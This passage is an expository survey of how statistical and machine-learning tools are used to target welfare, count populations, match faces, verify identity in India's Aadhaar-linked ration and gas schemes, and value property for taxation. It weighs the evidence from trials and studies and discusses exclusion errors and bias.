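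Shrinkage also makes programmes look less effective than they are. *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* (Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud, 2025) shows that if predictions move only *k* points for each point of true wealth, a trial that measures its results from the map will find only *k* times the true effect. With *k* at 0.5, a grant that raised wealth by 10 points would seem to have raised it by 5. The paper proposes estimating *k* on survey data kept out of training and dividing by it. This corrects the average effect but does not improve a list of recipients, because scaling up every prediction by the same factor leaves the villages in the same order and enlarges the random errors too.

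Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Point Predictions* that even a good model can make large errors. They trained a model on satellite images of about 70,000 neighbourhoods in 38 African countries and reached an R-squared of 0.75, near the top of published results. For each neighbourhood, they calculated a range wide enough to contain the true value nine times in ten. On a wealth scale from 0 to 100, the median range was 28.7 points wide. Centred on the average, a range of that width runs from households with basic floors and few durable goods to households with televisions and refrigerators.

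With a poverty line at 20 points, the model's best guesses misclassified 20 per cent of the neighbourhoods below the line as above it, and 13 per cent of those above the line as below it. (The second figure is a share of all the neighbourhoods above the line, so it is not an inclusion error in the sense used here.) To reduce these errors, the researchers leave a neighbourhood unclassified when the model's estimate is too uncertain. This version classified 69 per cent of neighbourhoods, with both kinds of error held to 5 per cent, and left the rest for a survey team. In simulations for seventeen countries, combining the model with surveys delivered more aid per eligible neighbourhood than surveying everywhere or paying everyone. The simulations assumed a cost for each survey. The 5 per cent limit holds on average, not for every group, and depends on recent survey data from a population like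 the one the programme will serve.

### City, countryside and phone

Much of satellite models' apparent skill at estimating wealth comes from distinguishing cities from countryside. Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023), in *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, trained the same kind of model in ten countries, including Nigeria, India and the United States. The rank correlation between predicted and measured wealth, where 1 would mean an identical order, was 0.71 to 0.83 nationally, compared with 0.51 to 0.74 among urban areas alone and 0.40 to 0.82 among rural areas alone. In every country, the correlation for at least one type of area was clearly lower than the national figure. A model's national score is therefore not a reliable guide for an agency that runs a programme only in cities, as many do.

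The researchers also simulated an aid programme for the poorest fifth of areas. In eight countries, the model gave rural areas a share of the aid 1 to 5 percentage points smaller than they would have received based on measured wealth. One reason is that most of the poorest places in these countries are rural, and errors can only move the very poorest places up the wealth ranking. In the Philippines and the United States, where wealth has less to do with living in a city, the model gave rural areas 2 to 3 points too much. It had apparently learned that built-up places are rich, so it missed poor city districts.

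Adjusting the predictions separately for urban and rural areas brought the shares of aid closer to the correct ones in several countries when the researchers already knew which places were urban. It seldom helped when they relied on a satellite model's estimate of which places were urban. In the Philippines and the United States, shifting each group's predictions to match its true average could make the errors worse by sending still more aid to rural areas.

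Phone records describe individuals rather than places, and models trained on them have already been used to choose recipients of emergency aid in Togo. In *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data*, Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues (2026) compared four countries using the same method. With participants' consent, they linked survey answers to phone records for 528 people in one rural province of Afghanistan, 773 across Côte d'Ivoire, 5,469 in Malawi's five largest cities and 4,345 across Togo. They trained models on about 2,000 features of each person's phone use.

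| What the model predicted | Correlation with survey answers, lowest to highest country |
|---|---|
| Assets | 0.20 to 0.59 |
| Consumption | 0.09 to 0.54 |
| Food security | 0.04 to 0.17 |
| Mental health | 0.01 to 0.23 |
| Income | −0.01 to 0.03 |

For a least-squares model, R-squared is the square of this correlation, so the rule for shrinkage applies. Togo's correlation of 0.59 for assets gives an R-squared of about 0.35, so a household two standard deviations below the average would appear, on average, only 0.7 standard deviations below it. In Afghanistan it would appear less than 0.1 below, so nearly everyone would look average. The result for income is worse still, and an estimate of a trader like Amina's monthly earnings would be no better than a guess, although her possessions would be easier to estimate. Kenya also bases health premiums for informal workers on estimated income,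 but it estimates that income from household traits.

As with satellites, part of the accuracy came from including both urban and rural people. In Togo and Côte d'Ivoire, models for the whole country reached correlations of 0.44 to 0.60 for assets, compared with 0.32 to 0.37 among rural people alone. Models using only call and text records were almost as accurate as those using all the data, so an agency might not need to collect mobile-money or internet data. The study covers only people with phones, and its single round of surveys cannot show whether a model would detect someone becoming poorer.

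### Missing or misplaced people

Before officials can estimate how poor a village is, they need to know that people live there. Gridded population datasets divide the world into squares 100 metres or a kilometre wide and give a headcount for each. Their makers start with census totals for whole districts and divide them among the squares. Some datasets, such as GPW, spread people evenly over each district without a trained model. Others, such as WorldPop, use satellite images of buildings, lights and roads to estimate which squares should get more people.

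Láng-Ritter, Keskinen and Tenkanen (2025), in *Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population*, checked these maps without a census by using official reports of how many people had to leave land flooded by large dams. They compared those reports with the number of people that five grids showed for the same land some years earlier, at 307 sites in 35 countries between 1975 and 2010. All five grids showed too few people. WorldPop was 53 per cent too low and GHS-POP, the worst, was 84 per cent too low. Because the error appeared in every grid, the researchers suspected the censuses behind them and asked whether official estimates of the world's population might be missing a significant number of people.

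The makers of the grids disagreed strongly. Uhl, Thomson and colleagues, in their *Reply to* that article, argue that the grids put people in the wrong place rather than leaving them out. The models assume that lakes stay where they are and cannot detect buildings that have since disappeared, so they will misplace the people of villages that are now under water. Uhl and colleagues estimate that reservoirs cause the grids to misplace less than 2 per cent of the world's rural population, and only slightly. According to WorldPop's *Global population data experts refute claims of systematic rural underrepresentation*, the differences between datasets largely disappear once the comparison includes land up to five kilometres from the reservoir.

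These critics were defending their own products, but a separate group raised other problems. *Billions uncounted?* (Koebe, Letouzé and colleagues, 2026) points out that people may leave long before a dam is finished. At one German site, the authorities bought up the settlements soon after the project began, almost 30 years before completion, so a grid for a date shortly before the flood would have been right to show few people there. At another, only about 13 people had to move, so an estimate of 7 would count as an error of nearly half. Small sites like these can distort a country's result, but not the headline figures, which compare the total for all 307 sites. The choice of countries matters more. Leaving out China, which has 203 of the sites, cuts GRUMP's error from 67 per cent to 12 but raises WorldPop's from 53 per cent to 71.

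Koebe and colleagues calculate that the result, taken literally, would mean that estimates of the world's population in 2010 missed between 1 and 2.6 billion people. The dam sites can't support such a claim because they are few, unusual and near water, and Láng-Ritter and colleagues call them unrepresentative. But grids that put people in the wrong place can still do harm, even when the district total is right. A health ministry using a grid to decide where to build a clinic needs to know which valley people live in.

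Population grids are also inaccurate in places that have not been flooded. *Scaling and Population Loss in Mexican Urban Centres* (2025) compared a grid with official census counts in Mexico's 69 metropolitan areas and found that the two differed by about 50 per cent on average across census tracts. The grid was least accurate at the edges of cities, where satellites have trouble telling one kind of settlement from another. *Geospatial foundation-model embeddings improve population estimation unevenly across space and scale* (2026) found that newer image models help, but more in some places and at some scales than others.

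### Losing the surveys

All these models depend on in-person household surveys. The most widely used source of labels in poorer countries is the Demographic and Health Surveys, a programme that the US Agency for International Development (USAID) funded. In *Poverty Mapping*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) count more than 400 of these surveys in over 90 countries since 1984, and put the cost of a year's survey in one country at 1.5 to 2 million dollars.

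The United States cut USAID's funding in 2025, and in September of that year Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud thought the survey programme was unlikely to collect new data. A model trained on old surveys will still produce an equally detailed map, but its estimates can become less accurate. The relationship between phone use and wealth changes as handsets get cheaper, and a type of roof that once marked a prosperous village may become common. Without a new survey, nobody can tell how far the estimates have drifted, estimate *k* again or work out how wide the range around each estimate should be.

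Smaller surveys than the old ones could replace the labels. In the four-country phone study, accuracy rose quickly up to a sample of 1,000 to 2,000 people and more slowly after that. A small sample can be used to train and check a model, but it includes few people from any one region or minority, and errors in the Sri Lankan and satellite tests were largest at that level.

### Searching for a face

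For faces, the trained model does the linking, and the operator sets a threshold, the similarity score above which the system reports a match. False matches increase with the size of the database, as in the search for Amina among 50 million records. If each comparison has a chance *p* of a false match, a search among *N* other people returns *N* × *p* false matches on average. At one in a million, a search of 180,000 faces returns an average of 0.18 false matches, so about one search in six returns at least one stranger.

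Vendors improve face recognition software every few months, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests it continually. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* that the accuracy gaps between vendors in database searches were narrowing in August 2026. Differences in accuracy between groups of people have lasted longer. In 2019 NIST found that false matches could be a hundred times as common among people from some countries as among people from others. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that such disparities remained in NIST's one-to-one tests in September 2026.

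The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives detailed figures from a test of the software that British police use to search custody photographs in the Police National Database. The laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly extras from acting agencies and police cadets. It searched for them among about 180,000 custody images, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women.

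When the volunteer's own picture was in the database, the software ranked it first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The trouble came in searches for people who were not there. At a threshold of 0.8, the share of these searches that returned a stranger varied greatly between groups:

| Person searched for | Searches that returned a false match |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
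| Men | 1.5% |
| Women | 3.8% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |
| Aged 21 to 29 | 5.2% |
| Aged 42 to 76 | 0.1% |

At a threshold of 0.9 the software made no false matches, but it missed more of the people who were in the database. It found 98 per cent of Asian volunteers, 91 per cent of white volunteers and 87 per cent of Black volunteers. A higher threshold therefore means that fewer innocent people are listed but more suspects are missed.

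The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) puts the real database at about 19 million images, roughly a hundred times as many as in the test, with some 25,000 searches a month. If it had the same mix of people and the same error rate per comparison as the test, a search at the 0.8 threshold for a Black woman who was not in it would return about eleven strangers. For a white person who was not in it, only about one search in 25 would return a stranger. The true figure for Black women is probably lower, because they are likely to make up a smaller share of a custody database than the one in six in the test. On the other hand, the volunteers' photographs were mostly clear, and stills from shop cameras often aren't.

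The laboratory points out that a false match affects people already on file, who may be listed as candidates because they look like someone else, rather than the unknown person in the photograph. Under police rules, a trained operator and then an investigating officer must examine each candidate, but the laboratory did not test how well they do so. The Home Office has bought a replacement that it says can run at settings with no significant difference between groups. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that forces had earlier pressed successfully to use a system known to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer suspects.

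Live recognition compares passers-by with a watchlist, which is usually much shorter than a custody archive, so false matches should be rarer. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that a London rail trial scanned more than 500,000 faces at a cost of £320,000 and produced one false match and no direct arrests. A low false-match rate does not measure how many wanted people walk past the camera.

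### Identifying anonymous writers

People can also be identified from what they write. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested language models on online accounts whose owners or matching accounts they already knew. In the best case, the models correctly matched 68 per cent of the accounts, and nine in ten of the matches they made were right. The best older method matched almost none at the same level of accuracy. The test covered people who had written enough in public to leave clues, so the rate for someone who posts rarely is likely to be much lower. But people who write often under a false name had been protected largely by the hours of work an investigator would have needed to find them.

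## Trials of biometric identity checks in welfare programmes

The harm from a failed fingerprint match depends on what happens next, which accuracy tests don't measure. If a reader fails to recognise a woman collecting her rice, the shopkeeper may serve her anyway, ask her to return the next day, or send her home with nothing. Economists have studied this in India, where two state governments used lotteries to choose which areas would introduce biometric checks first. In both trials, software compared a person's fingerprints with that person's own record, and no trained model estimated who was poor or who deserved help.

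### How a ration shop uses Aadhaar

Aadhaar is a 12-digit number that the Indian government began issuing in 2010. An operator records each person's fingerprints, irises and photograph at enrolment. About 1.24 billion people had a number by 2019. The number helps people prove who they are, but their claim to cheap grain depends on a separate record, the ration card.

India's Public Distribution System sells subsidised grain to some 800 million people through more than 500,000 shops, and costs about 1 per cent of national income. Each person on a ration card may buy 5 kilograms a month at 2 or 3 rupees a kilogram, 80 to 90 per cent below the market price. The price gap gives the dealers who run the shops a reason to sell the grain elsewhere. By one estimate, 42 per cent of the grain did not reach its intended recipients in 2011–12.

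In the eastern state of Jharkhand, the Aadhaar system has four parts:

1. **Linking.** At least one person on the ration card must obtain an Aadhaar number and have an official attach it to the card, at a special camp or a government office. Indian officials call this "seeding".
2. **Authentication.** The dealer types the card number into a handheld machine, which lists the household members with linked numbers. The customer puts a finger on the scanner, and the central database compares it with her stored prints. After three failures she can ask for a one-time password by text message.
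3. **Recording.** The machine shows what the household can still claim, which is this month's grain plus anything left over from last month. The dealer enters the sale.
4. **Reconciliation.** The government adds up the recorded sales, works out how much grain the dealer should have left, and ships only what he needs on top of that.

About four in five shops checked fingerprints online. Most of the rest stored the scans and uploaded them later, so they could not turn anyone away for a failed match. Under the old system, any family member on the card could collect the grain, neighbours sometimes collected for one another, and officials rarely looked at the dealer's paper ledger.

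Suppose a shop needs 100 sacks a month to serve everyone on its list, but customers buy only 85. Under the old rules, the government shipped 100 every month, and the dealer could quietly sell the other 15. With eight months of digital records, the government calculates that he should have 120 sacks left over, so it ships none. He sells 85 from stock and has 35 left, so the next month he receives 65. From the third month on, the government ships 85 and no longer pays for the other 15. The plan works if the 120 sacks are in his storeroom. If he sold them months ago, the shop will have nothing for its customers.

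Fingerprint checks can stop a dealer from claiming grain for people who do not exist or never came, but they cannot stop quantity fraud, in which he scans a woman's finger for 20 kilograms and hands her 18. People in Jharkhand call this cut *katauti*.

### Smartcards in Andhra Pradesh

The earlier trial covered cash payments in the southern Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, which introduced biometric smartcards for pensions and for the national rural employment scheme. The scheme pays villagers for work on public projects. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar first published the trial's results in 2016 and review the trial in *Integrating Biometric Authentication in India's Welfare Programs* (2022).

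The trial covered eight districts with about 20 million rural inhabitants. A lottery assigned their sub-districts to three phases between 2010 and 2012. The first to receive the cards formed the treatment group, and the last, which waited two years, formed the control group. The researchers carried out nearly 16,000 household surveys and matched the answers to the government's payment records to compare what the state paid with what people received.

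The delay between work and payment fell by 29 per cent, and workers spent 19 per cent less time collecting their pay. Weekly earnings from the scheme rose by 24 per cent while government spending did not rise, so the extra money came out of leakage, which was 30.8 per cent in the control areas and 12.7 percentage points lower in the areas that received the cards. Leakage from pensions roughly halved, from 6 to about 3 per cent. The employment scheme's workers saved time worth 260 million rupees, slightly more than the new system cost, and the fall in leakage was worth nine times the cost. Nine in ten people who used the cards for either programme preferred them to the old arrangement.

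The reform combined the fingerprint check with a second change: the state hired local agents to pay people in their villages, so that the money no longer passed through the official who reported how much work they had done. The lottery can't separate the effects of the two changes. Once a village had switched, payments became quicker even for people without a card, but leakage fell only for people who had enrolled. Muralidharan and colleagues conclude from this pattern that the agents made payment convenient and the biometrics cut the theft. This evidence is weaker than the rest because people chose whether to enrol, and those who did may have differed in other ways.

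### Three stages in Jharkhand

*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2020) reports a trial of biometrics by the same three economists in Jharkhand, which ranked 17th of 19 states on a governance index where Andhra Pradesh came third. Jharkhand's reforms had three stages, and only the first was randomised.

| Stage | Dates | Basis of the evidence |
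|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint authentication | From August 2016, or from April to May 2017 in the control areas | Randomised trial |
| Reconciliation of stocks | July to October 2017, everywhere at once | Before-and-after comparison |
| Deletion of ration cards | October 2016 to May 2018 | Description only |

A lottery assigned 87 of 132 sub-districts, spread across 10 districts, to receive the authentication machines early and the other 45 to receive them later. The researchers followed about 3,800 households, chosen to represent 15.1 million people with ration cards.

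In the control areas, the government shipped grain and other goods worth 579 rupees per card per month, measured as the saving against market prices. Households received 463 rupees' worth, so 20 per cent leaked. In any month, 15 per cent of households received nothing. Yet at most 3 per cent of the cards belonged to invented households, so fingerprint checks had few false claimants to detect.

Authentication did not reduce leakage, and the value of benefits that the average household received barely changed. Wasted trips to the shop doubled from 0.13 to 0.26 per household per month. The share of households that received nothing rose by 2.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.4 points, so the true effect could be zero or twice as large. Across the areas that the sample represents, the 2.4-point estimate would mean that nearly 300,000 more people received nothing.

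The result is much clearer for the 23 per cent of households that had no linked Aadhaar number when the machines arrived. These households were poorer and less educated. Their chance of receiving nothing rose by 10 percentage points, and on average they received 49 rupees a month less than the 390 received by similar households in the control areas. These were implementation errors in the World Food Programme's sense, because nobody had judged the families too well off to qualify for subsidised grain.

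In July 2017 the government began reconciliation, adjusting shipments of rice and wheat in all the sub-districts at once. This left no control group, so the researchers compared the following months with the trend before July. They also tracked sugar, salt and kerosene, which the government kept shipping as before, to check that nothing else had disrupted the shops.

The lottery still allowed a comparison between areas that started early and late. Shops in the early areas had been recording sales for eleven months and those in the late areas for only two, so the government believed they held an average of 7,715 and 3,346 kilograms of unsold grain respectively, and cut shipments accordingly. In the early areas, the value of shipments fell by 182 rupees per card, or 37 per cent, in the first month. Households lost 62 rupees of this and the rest came from reduced leakage. In the late areas,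 shipments fell by 92 rupees per card, of which households lost 20. The share of people who received nothing rose by 13 percentage points in the early areas and 4.3 in the late ones.

The researchers estimate from these figures that between 1.2 and 1.7 million more people went without rations that July, depending on when districts outside the study had received their machines. The journal version of *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar 2025) adds the 300,000 from the first stage and reports the study's best-known figure, that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point. Most of that total rests on the before-and-after comparison, not the lottery. It also includes people who missed only one month, so it does not mean that 2 million people went without grain for a year.

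In March 2017 Jharkhand's chief secretary announced that ration cards without a linked Aadhaar number would become invalid. Between October 2016 and May 2018 the state deleted 6 per cent of the cards in the study districts, three times the share it had deleted in the previous two years. It deleted 36 per cent of the unlinked cards and 2 per cent of the linked ones.

The Wire, an Indian news site, reports that the state deleted 213 of the 3,901 cards in the researchers' sample. Only 26 were fake, and the other 187 (88 per cent) belonged to real households. Some of these households may have been too well off to qualify, although most rural households in Jharkhand do qualify. This stage had no comparison group, so nobody can say how many of them would have lost their cards anyway.

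The family of Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old who died in September 2017, was one of the families that lost a ration card. Activists and neighbours said she had gone hungry after the family lost its rations, while the government blamed malaria. The state's food minister confirmed that officials had cancelled the card because it was not linked to an Aadhaar number.

### Did corruption fall?

The economists Jean Drèze and Reetika Khera, with Anmol Somanchi, had surveyed 890 households in Jharkhand in 2017 and concluded that authentication brought "pain without gain". The lottery confirmed this, and neither side disputes it. They disagree about reconciliation, which they debated on the policy site *Ideas for India* in 2020.

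Drèze, Khera and Somanchi first objected to how Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar had publicised their study. A tweet announcing it said that requiring Aadhaar had led to a considerable reduction in leakage, next to a title page with the words "experimental evidence", but the experiment had found no such reduction. In their reply, Muralidharan and his colleagues denied any intent to mislead but accepted that they should have said which result came from the experiment.

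The second objection goes deeper. Drèze and colleagues describe what happened in July 2017 as a temporary recovery of past leakage, not a lasting reduction. The month-by-month pattern helps to explain why. The researchers' model gives these changes in the early areas, compared with the earlier trend, in rupees per card:

| 2017 | Shipped by the government | Received by households | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
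| July | −182 | −62 | −121 |
| August | −118 | −49 | −70 |
| September | −54 | −36 | −19 |
| October | +10 | −23 | +32 |

The model fits a straight line through the four months, so the later rows are approximate, and small gaps are due to rounding. By October leakage was above its old trend, while households still received less than before. Over the four months, households bore 49 per cent of the cut in shipments. Dealers won exemptions throughout, and the government suspended the policy in November. It brought reconciliation back in August 2018, after the study had ended.

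Drèze and colleagues also show how reconciliation can harm someone whom the old system served. They imagine Olasi, a widow whose rough fingertips the scanner cannot read. The dealer used to give her rice anyway, because it cost him nothing. Once the government replaces only the grain he sells against a fingerprint, any rice he gives her comes out of his own stock. His old habit of giving her rice is an example of Scott's *mētis*.

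Muralidharan and colleagues defend their result on several grounds. Leakage fell abruptly in the month reconciliation began, and only for the goods it covered. The critics accept that exclusion rose in July, although that finding comes from the same comparison as the result they dispute. Shipments and benefits fell most in the areas where the lottery had given shops longer records. Before reconciliation started, dealers in those areas expected the going bribe for a new shop licence to be 72 per cent lower, which suggests that they foresaw smaller profits from theft, though only about a third of the dealers answered that question.

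These arguments are strong evidence that reconciliation caused the July fall, but much weaker evidence that it would keep leakage down. The study measures leakage as the gap between what the government ships and what households receive, so unsold grain in a dealer's storeroom counts as leaked. When the dealer later sells that grain to his customers, measured leakage falls even though nobody has become more honest. Under either side's explanation, leakage would fall more with longer records.

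The researchers also estimated what would have happened if the state had reset every dealer's recorded stock to zero, a "clean slate" that no one tried during the study. They used the lottery to compare shops with larger and smaller recorded stocks, then projected the pattern to a shop with none. Under the clean slate, shipments would have fallen by 59 rupees per card with no loss to households, and leakage would have dropped by about three quarters. Drèze and colleagues call this estimate very speculative. The lottery makes the difference in stocks credible, but the projection assumes that nine extra months with the machines changed nothing else, such as how well dealers had learned to get round them.

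### When failures fall on the same people

A low monthly failure rate can still leave many households without grain at least once a year. Suppose 2 per cent of households fail the check each month, meaning that every attempt they make that month fails and they go home without grain. If failures are independent from month to month, a household has a 78.5 per cent chance (0.98^12) of passing in all twelve months, and so a 21.5 per cent chance of failing in at least one.

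If instead the same people fail every time, 2 per cent of households fail in the year and the other 98 per cent never notice a problem. The monthly report looks identical in both cases. For 1,000 households with 20 failures a month:

| Who fails | Households that fail at least once in the year | Households that fail all twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, at random | 215 | Almost none |
| The same 10 each month, and 10 others at random | About 124 | 10 |
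| The same 20 each month | 20 | 20 |

Jharkhand's rule on leftover grain widens the difference. A household that misses one month can collect that grain the next month if the dealer still has it, so it then loses grain for good only if it fails two months in a row. If failures were random, only about 4 of the 1,000 households would do this in a year, while households that fail every month lose all their grain.

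The 10-point effect on households without a linked number suggests that exclusion in Jharkhand was closer to the bottom row of the table. Worn fingerprints would have the same effect, since a labourer's hands don't recover from month to month. An agency can only tell the cases apart by following the same households over time and counting lost months separately from failed scans. In a survey in Rajasthan, fewer than a quarter of beneficiaries matched on the first attempt, but about 96 per cent matched within four.

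### Why the two states differed

Poor phone signal and a disorganised state do not explain the harm well. Authentication did no more harm in parts of Jharkhand with weak connections, or in shops that checked fingerprints online, than elsewhere. The state was also able to carry out its plan, since more than 90 per cent of households in the early areas reported authentication within six months.

Muralidharan and colleagues attribute most of the difference between the two states to their governments' aims. Andhra Pradesh wanted to make payments easier for poor people. It had already tried the cards for four years in other districts and never made them compulsory. Two years into the rollout that was studied, fewer than half of payments went through a fingerprint check. When a scan failed, staff could take prints on paper or ask a trusted local official to vouch for the person. Jharkhand, following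 the central government, wanted to save money. It made authentication compulsory while nearly a quarter of households had no linked number, and its main fallback was a text message, which people without a phone could not receive.

Each government got roughly what it had aimed for. In Andhra Pradesh, workers and pensioners received the money that intermediaries no longer took, and public spending did not fall. In Jharkhand, the government recovered what intermediaries had been taking, along with some of the grain meant for households.

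This is a plausible account from people who watched both reforms, but it rests on two cases that differ in many respects. One programme paid cash through new agents, while the other distributed grain through existing dealers. A closer comparison is Krishna, a district of Andhra Pradesh that used Aadhaar in its ration shops and let village officials approve sales when the technology failed. In a survey there, 2 per cent of beneficiaries reported being refused rations because of a technical failure, and the surveyors found that officials had resolved these cases quickly. However, Krishna is the state's richest district, and the survey had no control group.

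Politics affected both reforms in ways the trials could not measure. In Andhra Pradesh, local officials who could no longer skim wages passed complaints about faulty machines to their superiors, and the state's leaders nearly scrapped a programme that was working. In Jharkhand, many officials dismissed reports of hunger as exaggeration by activists who opposed Aadhaar on principle.

Each lottery compared sub-districts within one state, so it could not detect effects that were the same across the state, such as a change in how people voted or in the power officials gained from the new records. The trials also provide little evidence about the effect of having an Aadhaar number at all, because in Jharkhand more than 90 per cent of households in both groups already had one. Neither trial tracked what other agencies did with the data.

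### Cooking gas and face matching in 2026

India has since extended biometric checks, which the Supreme Court has allowed for welfare benefits since 2018. The largest recent change concerns cooking gas. From 1 October 2026, a household can buy cylinders at the subsidised price only if the customer has passed a biometric Aadhaar check, according to IANS's *Aadhaar authentication mandatory for subsidised LPG refills from Oct 1* (2026). Customers can do this with the delivery worker, at a distributor's showroom or on an oil company's phone app. Those who prefer not to must register that choice, and can then buy smaller cylinders of 5 or 10 kilograms at the market price, where available.

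The subsidy was worth about 210 rupees on a standard 14.2-kilogram cylinder in September, so a family that uses six a year would lose about 1,260 rupees by opting out. Burt (2026), in *Aadhaar biometrics rule for subsidies effectively makes India's digital ID mandatory*, questions how voluntary the Aadhaar number remains under these terms.

There is some evidence that subsidised cooking gas is diverted from households. The government had earlier begun moving the subsidy into Aadhaar-linked bank accounts, district by district, but unexpectedly stopped. The economist Prabhat Barnwal used this as a natural experiment. According to Muralidharan and colleagues, he found that household purchases fell by 11 to 14 per cent under the new system and recovered when it ended, while the black-market price of fuel then dropped by 13 to 19 per cent. This suggests that businesses had been buying gas meant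 for households. Barnwal had no matching household survey, so some of the fall in purchases may have come from families who lost a subsidy they were entitled to.

The new rule avoids one of Jharkhand's mistakes. Most customers need to pass the check only once, so they do not risk failing it at every refill because of a worn fingerprint. The Jharkhand researchers had made a similar suggestion, to verify the list of beneficiaries from time to time instead of every purchase. Members of the scheme for poorer households, who have the most to lose, are checked more often. News On AIR's *Govt Clarifies LPG Biometric Aadhaar Authentication Required Only for Unauthenticated Customers* (2026) reports that the petroleum ministry said in March that these members must repeat the check every financial year to receive their targeted subsidy.

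As in the Jharkhand rollout, the rule also sets a deadline that arrives before everybody is ready. By 19 September, 274 million customers had completed the check, almost 90 per cent of the total, and roughly 30 million had not. Some of the remaining accounts may be duplicate or commercial ones, which the rule is meant to remove. Others may belong to people who are elderly or ill, or who live far from a distributor. The total does not show how many fall into each group. In August the oil companies had already extended an earlier deadline by a week to ease long queues and keep their websites from overloading, according to The Hitavada's *Final call for LPG e-KYC; Deadline ends today* (2026).

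Phones also allow identity checks by face instead of fingerprint. A customer can complete a face check at home, as NDTV's *LPG Gas Cylinder KYC* explains. Since July 2025 the central government has also required face matching for the take-home food that village childcare centres give to pregnant women and mothers of small children. A worker photographs the woman on a phone, and a trained model compares the picture with her record. Neither trial tested this kind of matching. It spares people with worn fingers, but it can fail because of a bad camera, poor light or a weak connection, and it may fail more often for some groups than for others. The ministry cannot use the Jharkhand estimates to predict how many mothers will go home without food, but they do suggest asking what the worker may do when the match fails.

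*Delhi High Court Seeks Centre's Stand On PIL Challenging Mandatory Aadhaar Authentication* (Thapliyal, 2026) reported on 30 September that the Delhi High Court had asked the central government to respond to a public-interest petition against the gas rule. The Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026) reported that by mid-October the court had sent notices to the government and the oil companies about the difficulties the check causes visually impaired people.

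## Trials and natural experiments on taxing and registering property

A woman who loses a month's rice because her fingerprint is worn wants the state to recognise her, but she may feel differently about an official who comes to value her house. Economists like property taxes because owners can't move a building to avoid them, and because its value tends to rise when the city paves the street. But many governments don't know what buildings their cities contain. Ali, Deininger and Wild (2018) report in *Using Satellite Imagery to Revolutionize Creation of Tax Maps* that only about a third of 159 countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, had mapped most of the private plots in their main city.

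### Valuing 45,000 properties from 1,654 visits

A tax roll lists the taxable properties in a place, with their owners and values. Sending an expert to value every property is slow and expensive, and the expert can take bribes for low valuations. Kananga, a city of more than a million people in the Democratic Republic of Congo, charges flat rates instead. The owner of a mud-brick house owes 3,000 Congolese francs a year, about 2 dollars, and the owner of a cement house owes 13,600. Nearly nine in ten properties are in the lower band, so their owners owe the same tax whatever the properties are worth.

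Bergeron, Fournier and colleagues (2023), in *Using Machine Learning to Create a Property Tax Roll*, tried to give each property its own value:

1. **Valuing a sample.** Government surveyors visited 1,654 randomly chosen properties, under 4 per cent of the city's 45,162. They measured plots and buildings and noted materials, wear and the number of fruit trees. Two senior officials, whom banks also hire to value collateral, turned these notes into a price.
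2. **Describing every property.** Tax collectors had already gone door to door, recording each property's position, walls, roof, fence and road. The researchers added distances to markets, schools and clinics, and the prices of the nearest surveyed houses.
3. **Training and predicting.** As with a poverty map, they trained several models on part of the sample, checked them on the rest, and used the best model to estimate the value of every other property.

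That model combined decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before, and relied heavily on the values of neighbouring houses. It explained 60 per cent of the variation in value. Only 22 per cent of its estimates came within 20 per cent of the surveyors' figures, and 54 per cent came within 50 per cent.

The researchers also trained models on photographs of the houses alone, which would spare a city door-to-door registration, but these did much worse. There were few photographs to learn from, and many were of low resolution or had trees and people in the way. Satellite images have worked better where other records are good. In Kigali, Ali and colleagues used them to calculate floor area from the outline and height of buildings, and combined this with sale prices from Rwanda's digital land registry. In Dakar, *Discretion versus algorithms* (Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr, 2026)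 calibrated a formula on valuations by licensed assessors.

| City | Valuations in the sample | What the model used for other properties | Variation explained | Estimates close to the valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kananga | 1,654 | Door-to-door records, location, neighbours' values | 60% | 22% within 20% |
| Kananga | 1,654 | Photographs of houses | 40% | 9% within 20% |
| Dakar | 4,916 | Built area, floors, neighbourhood | 86% | 61% within 30% |
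| Dakar | 4,916 | The same, plus features visible from the street | 90% | 63% within 30% |

The gap between the cities is smaller than it looks because the Dakar team predicted the logarithm of rental value, which gives the most expensive buildings less weight, and counted estimates as accurate within a wider margin.

The model's errors in Kananga are large, but the city's alternative is a tax with two rates. An estimate that is wrong by half still separates a 500-dollar house from a 5,000-dollar one. But an owner whose house the model overvalues by half would be taxed too much, and Bergeron and colleagues warn that taxpayers may be less willing to pay if they cannot follow the method.

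### When it makes sense to pay

Owners who ignore their bills make the best roll worthless. Economists treat the choice as a gamble. Let *t* be the tax, *F* the penalty on top of it, and *x* the chance that the government detects a non-payer and makes her pay both. Paying costs *t*. Not paying costs *x*(*t* + *F*) on average. An owner who cares only about money therefore pays when

*x* ≥ *t* / (*t* + *F*).

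With a tax of 100 and a further penalty of 50 for not paying, an owner pays if the chance *x* of having to pay both is at least 100/150, or two thirds. Okunogbe splits *x* into the chance *p* that the tax office identifies the non-payer and the chance *q* that it then enforces the penalty. Because *x* is *p* times *q*, better records alone may change nothing. If the office identifies every non-payer but acts against one in ten, *x* is 0.1 and the owner still doesn't pay.

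The condition is hard to meet in Liberia. The law adds up to 25 per cent of the tax for each year of delay, and interest adds another 15 per cent on average. After one year, the chance of enforcement would have to be about 71 per cent to meet the condition, but the revenue authority mostly sends letters. Some owners still pay, often because they need a tax clearance to import goods or bid for a government contract.

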